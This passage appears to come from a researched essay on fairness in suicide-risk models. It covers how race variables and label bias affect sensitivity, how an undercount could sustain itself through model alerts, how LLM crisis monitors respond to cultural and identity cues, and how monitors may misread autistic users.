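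Adding race left the overall AUC at 0.84 but lowered sensitivity from 53.5% to 43.2% for Black patients and from 48.9% to 38.9% for Hispanic patients. Sensitivity rose slightly for White patients. So the mechanism that may have operated in Coley's models does occur. Across the 25,073 visits by Black patients in the test data, the model with race missed about 735 more admissions but raised about 775 fewer false alarms.

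Licoppe and colleagues then repeated the experiment with equal numbers of visits from each group, keeping each group's admission rate unchanged. Black and Hispanic patients' predicted probabilities still fell when the model included race. This suggests that the groups' admission rates, not their small size, caused the shift. When the researchers shuffled the race labels, the shift disappeared.

Reeves and colleagues came closer to testing the mechanism for suicide itself. They used 35 million records of visits to Californian emergency departments for any complaint. The records covered 12.8 million patients, of whom 9,364 later died by suicide. Because suicide is rare, they trained their models on equal numbers of suicide and non-suicide records, which they drew in three ways. The "Blind" method ignored race when choosing records. The "Equity" method drew 7,500 suicide records and 7,500 others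 from each of four racial groups. This made suicide equally common in each group in the sample, so race alone could no longer predict it. The "Separate" method trained one model per group.

| Logistic regression | Black: sensitivity | Black: false positive rate | Black: AUC | White: sensitivity | White: false positive rate | White: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 30% | 7% | 0.73 | 76% | 43% | 0.73 |
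| Equity | 52% | 22% | 0.71 | 61% | 29% | 0.72 |
| Separate | 56% | 34% | 0.66 | 58% | 25% | 0.73 |

With Blind sampling, the model ranked Black and White patients equally well, but it caught 76% of White suicides and 30% of Black ones. It had learned to give higher scores to White patients, whose recorded suicide rate was over three times as high (161 against 47 per 100,000 records). Removing that difference from the training data closed most of the gap in detection. But balancing the data this way also changes what a model learns from every other predictor, so the experiment isolates race less cleanly than Licoppe's did.

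Equity sampling also tripled the false positive rate for Black patients. For every 100,000 of their records, it finds about 10 more suicide records and raises about 15,000 more false alarms, or about 1,450 for each additional one found. That may be tolerable if the response is a phone call after the patient goes home, which is what Reeves and colleagues had in mind.

At these rates, the Equity model would find about 9% fewer suicides than the Blind model across all the records of the four groups, with slightly more false alarms. It would find more Black, Hispanic and Asian patients but fewer White patients, who account for most of the recorded suicides. A health system that wanted to find as many people as possible would prefer the Blind model, provided the official counts were accurate.

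Training a separate model raised sensitivity for Black patients a little further but also weakened the ranking, probably because only 2,099 of their records preceded a suicide. The same weakness appeared in *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, where separate models, and models with interactions between race and other predictors, had lower AUCs for every group than a model without race. The drop was larger for minorities. Adding race as a simple predictor kept the overall AUC at 0.75 and narrowed the range between groups, but this was partly due to a change that helped no one, a fall in the AUC for Black patients from 0.79, which had been the highest, to 0.76.

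Separate models for each racial group can at least reveal that different features matter. In *Early prediction of Alzheimer’s disease using longitudinal electronic health records*, a 2026 study of US veterans, mentions of pain were among the top predictors for White patients, while "getting lost" was prominent for Black patients. The two models did about equally well on the day before diagnosis, with AUCs of 0.862 and 0.867, but this doesn't show that either group was better off than it would have been with a single model.

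Adding race to a model can also raise a minority's risk scores, if the group's recorded rate is higher than average. *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening* (2023) examined a diabetes model that ignored race. About 2% of Asian patients with a predicted risk of 1% had diabetes, compared with just under 1.5% of White patients with a predicted risk of 2%. Adding race brought predicted risk into line with actual risk. Judging whether adding race helps or harms a minority therefore requires knowing the recorded rates and how reliable they are.

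### Are Black suicides undercounted?

Officials may record a suicide as an accident or a death of undetermined intent more often when the person who died was Black, which Coley's team suggested as one reason for their results. But officials would have to miss almost four out of five suicides by Black patients and none by White patients for the true rates in the data to be equal. A smaller undercount is more plausible and would still distort a model.

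Rahman and colleagues (2022), in *Using Natural Language Processing to Improve Suicide Classification Requires Consideration of Race*, tried to estimate the undercount from text. They used the National Violent Death Reporting System, an American registry whose staff write short narratives of each death from coroner and police files. They trained classifiers on the narratives of known suicides and homicides in 37 states, then applied them to deaths of undetermined intent. A classifier trained on all races together labelled fewer than half of these deaths as suicides. Separate classifiers for each race labelled many more deaths among Black people as probable suicides, at a rate comparable to the usual one for White people. The phrases that best predicted suicide also differed by race.

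This is the opposite of Licoppe's result, where information about race made the model miss more of the Black patients who were admitted. The results differ because the researchers used race differently. Rahman's team used it to work out what counts as evidence of suicide in each group and to correct the records of past deaths. Licoppe's team used it to help predict each patient's outcome and took the hospital's records as the truth, as Coley's team did with the official causes of death.

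There are three good reasons to doubt Rahman's estimate. First, nobody knows which deaths of undetermined intent were suicides, so nobody can check whether the separate classifiers made fewer mistakes or just called more deaths suicides. Second, the classifiers learned to tell suicide from *homicide*, but for an overdose the realistic alternative to suicide is usually an accident. A classifier may classify an accidental overdose as a suicide because the narrative mentions no attacker. Third, the registry's staff can see the official ruling when they write the narratives, so the wording of a narrative about a "known suicide" may partly reflect the ruling.

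The narratives may also be less informative for Black people. Rahman writes in Scientific American that Black people's death reports are shorter, and that in undetermined cases there is too little text to judge intent. The article also cites a study in which a fifth of Black Americans who died by suicide left a note, compared with a third of White Americans. A classifier that relies on mentions of notes will miss a larger share of suicides among Black people.

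*Not discussed* (Mezuk, Kalesnikava and colleagues, 2021) found a more mixed picture in the registry's narratives for 233,108 suicides and undetermined deaths. The narrative from police files was missing for 24% of Black people and 19% of White people, but the one from coroners' files was missing slightly less often for Black people (4.1%) than for White people (5.2%). Narratives were shorter for some minority groups than for White people, and they were also shorter for men, older people and people with less education.

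Sparse case files could bias Rahman's estimate in either direction. If the narratives of known Black suicides are short, a classifier trained only on them learns to label a death a suicide on less evidence. That is the right adjustment if investigators looked into these deaths less carefully, but it also causes the classifier to mislabel more accidents that left little to write about. Experts could settle this by re-examining the full files for a sample of the deaths, without seeing the person's race or the classifier's label.

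The registry may have problems beyond the rulings. In more recent work using a similar approach, Arseniev-Koehler, of Purdue University, finds that its coded fields may undercount mental distress, partly because staff record it inconsistently. In her preliminary results, the undercount also seems to vary by race.

### Label bias

Errors like these cause label bias, meaning recorded outcomes are wrong more often in some groups than in others. Adding race to the model doesn't remove it. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) shows this with diabetes, where a blood test can reveal cases that doctors missed. A model trained to predict doctors' diagnoses from age, body mass index and race gave scores that were too low in every group, and most of all for minorities. With race included, the model can learn how often doctors diagnose diabetes in each group, but those diagnoses leave out the cases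 doctors missed.

This probably also affects *Predicting Depression Risk in Patients With Cancer Using Multimodal Data* (de Hond, van Buchem and colleagues, 2024), which describes a model to predict depression in the first month of chemotherapy or radiotherapy. Of 16,159 patients, 437 (2.7%) were diagnosed with depression in that month. The AUC was 0.74 with or without race and ethnicity, and adding them did not improve calibration.

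The model overestimated the risk for Asian patients compared with their recorded diagnoses. Of these patients, 1.6% received a diagnosis, half the rate among White patients. But up to a fifth of cancer patients are thought to have depression, so doctors evidently miss most cases. An oncologist could easily attribute fatigue and poor sleep to the cancer, and the studies of Chinese outpatients suggest that some patients will mention those symptoms first. If doctors miss depression more often in Asian patients, the model's "overestimate" may have been closer to the truth than the diagnoses, in which case a race variable that fitted the diagnoses better would have made the model worse.

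For Black patients, the model underestimated even the recorded rate, yet its AUC was 0.92, compared with 0.74 for White patients. AUC measures only how well a model ranks patients by risk, so it can be high even when the predicted risks are too low. De Hond and colleagues advise caution because fewer than 20 Black patients had a recorded diagnosis.

A surprisingly high performance score for a minority group can be a reason for caution. *Paradoxical inflation of prediction model performance measures in minority patient subgroups* (Ladhania, Ho and colleagues, 2026) investigated a model that predicts which patients will keep taking opioids after surgery. Its AUC was 0.93 for Black patients, who made up less than 5% of the sample, and 0.86 for White patients. When the researchers matched each Black patient with one or two White patients of similar age, health and circumstances, the AUC for the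 matched White patients rose to 0.88 or 0.89, and the remaining gap was no longer statistically significant.

They think "upstream bias", meaning distortions that enter the data before anyone trains a model, can make performance look better than it is. The Black patients varied more in pain, illness and neighbourhood disadvantage, and people who differ greatly are easier to rank. Matching supports this explanation of the gap, but it can't show that the differences came from biased care or faulty records, because patients' health and circumstances may really have varied more.

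Label bias can inflate performance even more directly. Suppose that 100 people in a group are depressed and doctors diagnose only the 40 most severe cases. A monitor catches 32 of those 40 and 18 of the other 60. An auditor who relies on the diagnoses will report a sensitivity of 80%, when the monitor has found only half of the depressed people. (These numbers are invented.)

One remedy is to predict something that people record more fairly. The standard example is a commercial tool that hospitals used to choose patients for extra care, which predicted medical costs as a stand-in for illness. Black patients were less likely to get a place than equally sick White patients, because hospitals had spent less on them. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026) used data from that case to compare two models that differed only in whether they were trained to predict costs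 or health. Relative to White patients, the cost model underestimated Black patients' chronic conditions by 0.47 conditions more than the health model did, a large difference given that the average patient had 1.35.

If only the faulty label is available, using fewer predictors can help. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) trained a simple and a complex model on future costs and compared how many patients with high medical needs each would enrol. Leaving out predictors improved both accuracy and equity. Some predictors mostly help a model predict errors in the label, such as those caused by differences in who gets expensive care. Race may do the same in a suicide model. If officials undercount Black suicides, adding race will improve predictions of which deaths they record as suicide but worsen predictions of who dies by suicide.

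Suicide-risk models can predict attempts instead of deaths, and attempts are much more common. In the health-system data analysed in *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors*, an attempt followed 0.65% of mental health visits within 90 days and a death 0.023%, so a model has about 28 times as many positive cases to learn from. Kaiser Permanente in Washington uses a model that predicts attempts, and its research institute says an audit found no racial or ethnic disparities in the model's performance. Part of that result could come from the labels, however, because the records omit attempts that people survive without seeing a doctor. If such attempts are more common in one group, the audit will overstate the model's sensitivity for that group.

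### How an undercount can sustain itself

An undercount may outlast the conditions that produced it, because a monitor's alerts affect what future records contain. Suppose that in each of two groups of patients, 100 people die by suicide every year. Investigators rule the death a suicide 90% of the time if the medical record mentions suicidal thoughts and 50% of the time if it doesn't. At first, staff have noted such thoughts for 60 of the 100 in group A but only 30 of the 100 in group B. The official counts are therefore 74 suicides in group A and 62 in group B. (All of these figures are invented.)

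A model trained on those counts learns that suicide is rarer in group B and gives its members lower scores. It flags 70 of the people in group A who will die the following year, and 40 of those in group B. Staff talk to everyone it flags and note their suicidal thoughts. If the conversations prevent no deaths, the official counts rise to 78 and 66. Recording has improved in both groups, but group B's count is still 12 lower, so the next model will learn the same false difference. If the model had flagged 70 people in each group, both counts would have been 78.

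| Per 100 suicides in each group | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts on record, first year | 60 | 30 |
| Officially counted as suicides | 74 | 62 |
| Flagged by the model, next year | 70 | 40 |
| Officially counted as suicides | 78 | 66 |

If the conversations save lives, they will save more in group A, which is a worse injustice than the uneven statistics. Saving lives would also weaken the loop, because the deaths that staff prevent drop out of group A's count. If staff prevented one in ten deaths among flagged people, the counts would average 71.7 and 62.4, a gap of about 9 instead of 12.

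The loop can occur without a race variable, because a model without one will still give members of group B lower scores if they have fewer diagnoses on record. Adding a race variable makes this worse, because it lowers the scores even of group B members whose records are as full as anyone else's. In an interview with MDedge, Coley said that using either of her team's models would widen existing gaps in care. Her comment concerns only the link from low scores to less help. None of these studies followed a monitor in use long enough to see whether its alerts changed how investigators ruled on later deaths, so the complete loop remains a hypothesis.

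A health system could interrupt it by screening a random sample of patients whom the model did not flag. Staff would then document suicidal thoughts in both groups regardless of the scores, and the health system could compare how many at-risk people the model missed in each.

### Later audits and an American Indian health system

Researchers who ran audits like Coley's on other patients have found anything from no racial differences to large ones. *Predicting suicide death after emergency department visits* covers about 2.1 million visits with a diagnosis of mental illness or self-harm, 899 of them followed by suicide within 90 days. Its model had an AUC of 0.823 and performed similarly across racial and ethnic groups. *Machine Learning Model for Predicting Suicide Risks Among Patients*, a July 2026 study of patients with post-traumatic stress disorder who received opioids, reports comparable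 error rates for Black and White patients.

A model of suicide attempts at Kaiser Permanente in Northern California performed much less evenly across racial groups. With the threshold set so that 99% of visits without a later attempt raised no alarm, sensitivity ranged from 7% for patients of other or unreported race to 38% for Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients (Healio, 2023). Predictions were also poor for patients with no recorded race in Coley's study. A race variable can't fix that, and a model that includes one needs a rule for scoring these patients.

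The worst AUC in Coley's study was for American Indian and Alaska Native patients, whose national suicide rate is higher than any other group's. The data included so few deaths that it was hard to tell whether the models had failed or there was too little evidence to judge them. In *Performance of Machine Learning Suicide Risk Models in an American Indian Population*, Haroz, Rebman and colleagues (2024) tested two existing models at an Indian Health Service unit in the Southwest. They worked with the White Mountain Apache Tribe, whose council approved the study. They had records of 16,835 adults, of whom 324 had attempted suicide and 37 had died by suicide. The researchers expected the models to perform worse than they had elsewhere.

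One model came from the Mental Health Research Network, which also supported Coley's study. Its AUC for suicide attempts within 90 days was 0.81, even though American Indian patients had made only 1.1% of the visits on which its developers tested it. The other model, from Vanderbilt University, had an AUC of 0.68, barely above the 0.66 of the clinic's existing screening. For deaths, the network's model had an AUC of 0.86, while existing screening had identified none of the people who died.

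The network's model uses patients' answers to the PHQ-9, including the question about thoughts of death and self-harm, while the Vanderbilt model relies on diagnosis, procedure and medication codes. That may explain some of the difference, since a direct answer depends less on whether a doctor has made a diagnosis. Neither model included features designed for Apache patients.

A good AUC in this clinic doesn't mean that a threshold from elsewhere would work. In the visits that Haroz's team analysed, 94% of the patients were American Indian or Alaska Native, so a model that raised or lowered the whole group's scores would hardly change the ranking. The clinic would have to choose a threshold from its own data, which avoids the problem that Black patients faced in Coley's study, where their scores were ranked against everyone else's.

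The network's model did not beat screening at a similar sensitivity. Screening had identified 32% of the attempts, and staff using it would have to evaluate 39 flagged visits to find one that preceded an attempt. With the model at a sensitivity of 35%, they would have to evaluate 50, a difference well within the margin of error. The model's advantage is that staff can lower its threshold to find people whom screening misses. Haroz and colleagues estimate that to catch 70% of the visits before an attempt, staff would have to evaluate 123 flagged visits for each one they found.

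## Cultural cues in monitors built on large language models

Health systems that build risk models have to decide whether to include race. Designers have less control over such information when a monitor runs on a large language model, because the model reads whatever the user writes, including a name, a mention of Ramadan or the words "I'm from Korea". Any of these can change the model's judgment even if no one has written a rule about them. *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* uses the term "implicit bias" for such shifts in diagnosis.

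Comparing one message with and without the cue reveals a shift, but an evaluator needs a second pair of messages to tell a general bonus for the group (the *c* term) from a different reading of one complaint (the *d* term). Suppose a question about pharmacy hours scores 1 on its own and 2 with "I'm from Korea" in front, while a message about a heavy chest scores 6 and 10. (The scores are invented.) The cue adds 1 point to anything, so *c* is 1, and the rest of its effect on the chest message is

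*d* = (10 − 6) − (2 − 1) = 3

### Asking a model to play a depressed patient

*Somatic in the East, Psychological in the West?* (Sakai, An and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models associate nationalities with particular symptoms of depression. The researchers told each model that it was, for example, "a Japanese person with depression" and had it choose one, three or five symptoms from a list of 14. The Eastern personas were Japanese, Chinese and Indian, and the Western ones were American, Canadian and Australian. Five of the symptoms were bodily, such as fatigue and poor sleep, and nine were psychological, such as depressed mood and guilt. In a second version of the prompt, the researchers also told the model to pay close attention to its cultural background.

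The researchers ran every combination 100 times on GPT-4o and four small open models. They measured what they call cultural alignment:

alignment = P(bodily | Eastern persona) − P(bodily | Western persona)

Here P is the share of the chosen symptoms that are bodily, averaged over three countries. A positive value matches the contrast that Sakai and colleagues took from clinical research. Five models, three symptom counts and two prompts made 30 settings in English, and only three of them gave a positive value. In 12 others, the two shares were equal after rounding. In the remaining 15, the models gave more bodily symptoms to the Western personas, usually by a few percentage points.

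All three positive values came from settings in which the model could choose only one symptom.

| One symptom allowed | Bodily share, nationality only: Eastern, Western | Alignment | Bodily share, with cultural instruction: Eastern, Western | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64%, 67% | −0.03 | 73%, 38% | +0.35 |
| Llama | 54%, 65% | −0.11 | 57%, 49% | +0.08 |
| Qwen | 62%, 58% | +0.04 | 82%, 100% | −0.18 |
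| DeepSeek (small version) | 0%, 0% | 0 | 3%, 5% | −0.02 |
| Gemma | 0%, 0% | 0 | 0%, 0% | 0 |

GPT-4o responded most to the instruction, but mainly by making the Western personas more psychological. Their bodily share fell by 29 points, while the Eastern share rose by only 9. The same instruction moved Qwen in the wrong direction and had no effect on Gemma. When GPT-4o could choose three symptoms, its gap disappeared (32% for Eastern personas and 34% for Western ones).

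The gap probably disappeared because the models chose fatigue, depressed mood and loss of interest far more often than most other symptoms, whatever the nationality. Choosing exactly those three gives a bodily share of 33%, and most of the three-symptom results are close to that. The models almost never chose suicidal thoughts in English, which Sakai and colleagues suspect may be a side effect of safety training.

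Writing the prompts for the Eastern personas in Japanese, Chinese or Hindi raised alignment in half of the settings. It raised alignment every time for the small DeepSeek model and lowered it every time for GPT-4o, so a designer can't assume that prompting in the local language brings out the right cultural knowledge.

### Does the test reward a stereotype?

The alignment formula has no target value, so a model that gave every Eastern persona a bodily symptom and every Western persona a psychological one would get the maximum score of 1, although no clinical study has found a difference that extreme. The clinical gap also depends on the question asked. Parker's two groups differed widely in the complaint that brought them to the clinic, but hardly at all in insomnia and general aches on a checklist. A model that gives every persona the same answer may therefore be closer to the checklist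 results than one that passes the test.

Grouping India with China and Japan makes the target even less certain. One of the studies Sakai and colleagues cite for India compared the symptoms that Indian and American psychiatrists emphasize, not the symptoms that patients report.

Still, the test has some merit. Allowing only one symptom is a little like asking patients for their main complaint, which is where the clinical contrast is strongest. Sakai and colleagues also acknowledge that the contrast may depend on the situation, and they checked the models against particular findings as well as the broad one. Parker found suicidal thoughts more common among the Malaysian Chinese patients than among the Australians, but no setting reproduced this. For each psychological symptom the researchers checked, at most three settings matched the clinical result.

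Even under this narrower check, a "Chinese" persona would have to report depressed mood less often than an Australian and more often than a Canadian to match both Parker and Dere. Parker's patients were in Malaysia and Dere's in Changsha, but the models were told only "Chinese".

The experiment is better evidence about the effect of nationality labels than about culture. It shows that a designer who added a nationality to these models' prompts could not have predicted whether or how the models' answers would change. But it doesn't show how the same models would perform as monitors, because inventing a patient's symptoms is a different task from reading a user's message.

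### The same case with a different nationality or race

Levkovich, Shinan-Altman and Elyoseph (2024), in *Can large language models be sensitive to culture suicide risk assessment?*, tested a task closer to a monitor's. They gave ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4 descriptions of people from South Korea, which has a high suicide rate, and Greece, which has a low one. The models rated the likelihood of suicidal thoughts, an attempt, a serious attempt and death. ChatGPT-4 rated a serious attempt and death as more likely for the South Korean characters, but not suicidal thoughts or an attempt. It also rated all four as more likely for men than for women.

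Levkovich and colleagues describe the models as sensitive to cultural nuances. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT-4 had learned that South Korea has more suicides. That would be a *c* term and would require no knowledge of how Koreans express distress. If a monitor worked this way, every message from a Korean user would start closer to the threshold. A designer might defend that by citing national statistics, but those may be a poor guide to the risk for a Korean student in Toronto.

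A cue can also change what happens after the risk assessment. Sakai and colleagues summarize a 2025 study in which Ayoub Bouguettaya and colleagues gave four language models psychiatric cases in three versions, with the patient's race left out, implied or stated. The diagnoses mostly stayed the same, but the recommended treatment often changed when the patient was African American. An auditor who compared only how often a monitor flagged each group would miss this kind of difference in the help people were offered.

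### Missing a local sign

Models can also fail because they don't recognize what a detail means in a particular place. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models may struggle to detect culturally embedded filicide-suicide risks*, asked six models to assess the dangers in a very short Taiwanese story. Its narrator is a six-year-old girl, and it hints at her mother's plans through preparations for a suicide method well known in Taiwan.

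All six models identified the domestic violence. OpenAI's o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Sonar Large also identified the suicide risk, while OpenAI's GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and the small Gemma 2 missed it and treated the mother's isolation as only a psychological reaction. None correctly interpreted the cultural background to her decision to spare her daughter. One story can't establish how often models miss such signs, but it shows that two models from the same company can interpret the same clue differently.

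Models also miss indirect statements in ordinary American English, so some of the difficulty is not cultural. *InvisibleBench* (Madad, 2025) tested four models as companions for people caring for a sick or elderly relative. On average, the models detected 36.9% of explicit crisis signals, such as "I want to die", and 13.8% of masked ones, such as "I don't know how much longer I can keep doing this".

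| Model | Explicit signals detected | Masked signals detected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.3% | 31.2% |
| DeepSeek Chat v3 | 42.5% | 12.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.7% | 6.5% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 18.2% | 5.3% |

The gap between the columns is more believable than the rates. Madad works for a company that makes AI for caregivers, wrote 17 scripted English scenarios, and had another model score the results without first checking it against human experts. The explicit rates are surprisingly low, given that Verily's filter caught at least 98% of crises in Nelson's tests. Many exhausted carers who are in no danger say that they can't keep going, so a monitor that caught every masked signal might raise many false alarms. The detection rates come without a false positive rate, which would show how common those would be.

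Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Identify Implicit Suicidal Ideation?*, found a similar weakness using more than 1,200 synthetic messages containing indirect signs of suicidal thinking. They tested eight models, both with a neutral prompt and with a hint that the other person was going through something difficult, and most struggled to recognize subtle signs. GPT-4 wrote the messages and graded the responses, so the test may reflect how that model portrays and judges indirect signs.

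### What has changed with newer models

Companies have since replaced most of these models, and results in this area go out of date quickly. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compares the August and October 2025 versions of GPT-5 on difficult conversations. The score for handling mental health rose from 0.273 to 0.926, and the score for messages showing self-harm intent rose from 0.874 to 0.933. The addendum does not break these scores down by group, so the model could have improved less for some groups than for others.

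Goel, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) provide the best recent evidence on stated identity in *CompAIssionate Other*. They added a sentence such as "I'm Muslim" or "I'm White" to the start of 1,154 social media posts expressing suicidal thoughts or self-harm and 153 about distress without suicidal content. They then compared the responses of six models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.5.

Whether a model recognized the suicide risk depended far more on the model than on the stated identity. Recognition ranged from 50% for the small Phi-4-mini to 96–98% for Gemini, but within each model it differed by less than 2% between marginalized and majority identities. The models also offered crisis resources equally often to both groups.

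This is only partly reassuring. Goel and colleagues limited the suicide-risk test to posts in which two screenings had found suicidal thoughts or behaviour, so most were probably well above any sensible threshold. A cue that shifts the score by a few points would be more likely to change the verdict on a vague message. The comparison also averages nine marginalized identities, which could hide effects in opposite directions. Finally, adding "I'm an immigrant" to someone else's post doesn't change how the rest is written, so the test can't show whether a model misses how immigrants express distress.

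The writer's identity did change how the models explained the distress. Gemini attributed it to a marginalized identity in 4.6% of responses on one set of posts and 8.7% on the other, compared with 0.5% and 0.3% for majority identities. Qwen3.5's figures were almost the same. The rates were highest for immigrants, whose distress Gemini linked to being an immigrant in 14% and 34% of responses. In one case, a model mentioned a White writer's "financial worries" but told an immigrant with the same post that the added stress was "your immigration status".

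Such an explanation may sometimes be right, since discrimination harms mental health, but nothing in these posts supported it. A monitor that summarizes posts for a human reviewer could make the same mistake, for example by reporting that a user is worried about immigration when the user wrote about rent.

Newer models do seem to respond to a stated country, at least when they give advice. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) compares 840 responses to personal dilemmas from GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini with World Values Survey answers from ten countries. All three models changed their advice when given the country. Their advice for Japan was more traditional than the survey supports, which the study attributes to stereotypes. In the local language, Claude's advice became more collectivist and Gemini's more individualist, while GPT-5.4's stayed the same. A model that overestimates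 how traditional Japanese people are could also overestimate how traditionally they express despair, though the dilemmas in this study were not about suicide.

The most relevant recent test involving indirect, local expressions of distress comes from Singapore. For *VEILED-SH*, Tan, Chua and colleagues (2026) assembled 10,003 messages, about nine in ten from local sources. Mental health practitioners advised on local youth slang, such as "barcode" for self-harm scars. Five models, including GPT 5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, responded to 2,001 of the messages.

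The models gave emotional support at least 90% of the time when a response should have included it, but asked a clarifying question between 60% and 82.5% of the time when one was needed. That lower rate is a weakness when people use broad idioms, such as "tension" in Dhaka.

However, the correct response to these messages is hard to determine. Six practitioners labelled 30 of them, and two practitioners from the same profession shared, on average, only about half of their labels. Tan and colleagues then built an automated copy of each practitioner to label the rest. One copy labelled 55% of the messages harmless and another only 34%. The study reports no detection rate and doesn't compare local expressions with ordinary English ones, so it doesn't show whether the new models still do worse on local expressions.

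Language remains a problem for small models. In *Creating Multilingual Mental Health Dialogue Datasets*, Xu and Abdullah (2026) generated interviews with 12 fictional depressed patients, varying only each patient's nationality and language. Other models then judged which of two patients was more depressed. GPT-4o-mini was right 95% of the time in English and 92% in Bengali, a difference of two comparisons. The small Llama model fell from 84% to 45%, no better than chance. Poorly generated interviews may explain part of the drop, but not all of it, because GPT-4o-mini judged the same Bengali interviews well.

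Translation may help in such cases. *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (2026) reports that classifiers can perform as well on English translations of Levantine Arabic calls as on the originals. Raihan's team found that performance dropped with translation, but they had translated their posts into English and back.

### What a cultural instruction can do

Adding a sentence about culture to a monitor's prompt is most likely to help if the sentence supplies a specific fact, such as what "barcode" can mean or which product people in Taiwan would recognize as a suicide method. The model can use the fact no matter who the writer is, and the designer can test it directly, for example on the models that missed the danger in the Taiwanese story.

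Instructions can also make a model less likely to blame a writer's identity. When Goel and colleagues replaced a simple request to be helpful and empathetic with a protocol written with a clinician, the share of responses that did so fell to 0.3% on one set of posts and 0.8% on the other. The models also provided crisis resources in at least 93% of responses. But they engaged less with identity in general, which could be a loss for someone whose distress comes from racism. The protocol contained many instructions, so it isn't clear which ones caused these changes.

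A generalization such as "Chinese users often express depression through the body" is much harder to control in a prompt than in a points system. The designer of a points system can make it worth 5 points, but in a prompt its weight depends on the model, and Sakai's results show how erratic that weight can be. The generalization also leaves out how often Chinese users without depression mention their bodies. If it is false, a model that follows instructions faithfully will do more harm than one that ignores them. Unless users say they are Chinese, the model also has to infer this from their names and language.

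An instruction may also work differently after the underlying model changes. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than their predecessors, and that it had largely fixed this by updating the system prompt of its Claude app. A company that builds its own monitor on one of these models would have to write and test its own fix.

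Testing a cultural instruction therefore means repeating the four-message comparison with and without the added sentence, over many messages and after every model update. The change in *d* is the weight the model has given to the generalization. If *c* changes too, the instruction is also raising or lowering the scores of people from that country who only ask routine questions, such as when the pharmacy closes.

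## How monitors read autistic and other neurodivergent users

The way people express distress can also vary with neurotype. Neurodivergent people, such as those with autism or ADHD, have brains that develop differently from most people's. Most of the research concerns autism, which involves differences in social communication and restricted or repetitive patterns of behaviour. Autistic people are more likely than others to die by suicide, and some common autistic traits can make a message look calmer or more alarming than the writer's situation warrants. However, no published audit appears to measure how often a crisis monitor misses autistic users in crisis or flags autistic users by mistake. The case for an "autistic expression" feature therefore rests on studies of questionnaires, clinics and other kinds of software.

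### Why expression and risk can come apart

Some autistic people have alexithymia, which is difficulty identifying and describing one's own thoughts and feelings. Someone with alexithymia may notice that they have stopped eating and can't answer emails, without recognizing this as despair. A monitor that scans for words like "hopeless" would find little evidence of that despair in their messages.

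A follow-up question can clarify a vague phrase like "tension", but only if the user understands the question as the designer intended. If a chatbot asks "Are you safe right now?", a user who takes the words literally might say yes because the front door is locked.

Tone can lead a monitor to underestimate or overestimate risk. A monitor that has learned to associate danger with emotional language may score a flat statement of suicidal intent too low. But not all autistic people sound flat. One of the 33 people interviewed for *Autistic Adults' Experiences Seeking and Receiving Support for Mental Health* (Wilson, Brown and colleagues, 2025) described being "quite emotional" and needing staff who wouldn't get angry about it.

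Tone probably matters even more when a monitor analyses speech. *Acoustic and Machine Learning Methods for Speech-Based Suicide Risk Assessment* (2025) reviews 33 studies of suicide risk and the voice, most of which tested classifiers. If such a classifier treats a monotonous voice as a sign of risk, it could wrongly flag autistic people who always speak that way.

Many autistic people also camouflage, or mask, their autistic traits to fit in. *Suicidal Thoughts and Behaviors in People on the Autism Spectrum* (Reid, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) cites a study in which camouflaging predicted suicidal thoughts and behaviour even after adjusting for depression, anxiety and employment. So some of the people at greatest risk may be the hardest for a monitor to read. Camouflaging can also lead to autistic burnout, a state of exhaustion, withdrawal and lost skills that Reid and colleagues distinguish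 from depression. Someone in burnout may write that they can no longer cook or hold a conversation, and a monitor tuned to detect sadness could miss these signs.

Repetition can also lead to false alarms. A user with an intense interest in shipwrecks may write hundreds of messages about people drowning, any of which could be wrongly flagged. A designer could set the monitor to discount subjects that a user often brings up, but that would be dangerous for people whose recurring subject is suicide. Reid and colleagues describe a study of 16 emergency department charts of suicidal autistic adults, in which persistent, recurrent thoughts of suicide were a common theme.

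### How high the risk is

Estimates of autistic people's excess suicide risk vary widely. In a Swedish register study summarized in *A 20‐year study of suicide death in a statewide autism population*, 0.31% of autistic people died by suicide, compared with 0.04% of the general population. Autistic women's odds of suicide were 13 times those of other women. *The effectiveness, cost-effectiveness and experiences of interventions to reduce suicidality* mistakenly gives the Swedish increase as 2.56-fold. According to *Citation Context Analysis of Autism Mortality and Suicide Findings*, that figure covers deaths from any cause, and the odds of suicide were 7.55 times as high.

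*Self-Harm Events and Suicide Deaths Among Autistic Individuals in Ontario, Canada* (Lai, Saunders and colleagues, 2023) found a smaller excess. Autistic women and girls died by suicide at about twice the rate of their non-autistic peers. For men and boys the rate was 1.34 times as high, with a confidence interval that just includes no difference. Only 74 autistic people in the study died by suicide, so both figures are imprecise. After the researchers adjusted for psychiatric diagnoses and other factors, the excess in suicide deaths disappeared, but self-harm that led to emergency care was still 1.83 times as frequent among autistic females and 1.47 times as frequent among autistic males.

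Autistic patients are at higher risk overall because they are much more likely to have psychiatric diagnoses. A hospital model that already includes those diagnoses may therefore gain little from an autism variable when it predicts deaths. A chatbot usually doesn't have a user's diagnoses, so learning that the user is autistic could justify a somewhat higher risk estimate. That adjustment would be a *c* term, so it wouldn't help the monitor interpret any particular phrase.

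Health records are also a poor source of labels for this group. *Suicide attempt risk in autism* (Baker, Lam et al., 2026) examined the records of 2.3 million autistic Americans aged five or older and found that only 1.7% had a recorded suicide attempt between 2016 and 2025. In the meta-analyses it cites, 15–24% of autistic people report having ever attempted suicide. The shorter period and the inclusion of young children explain part of the gap, but hospital codes are also known to miss many attempts. The paper adds that most existing models based on health records were developed for general psychiatric patients and veterans, and that important predictors may differ for autistic people.

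### Questionnaires that autistic adults read differently

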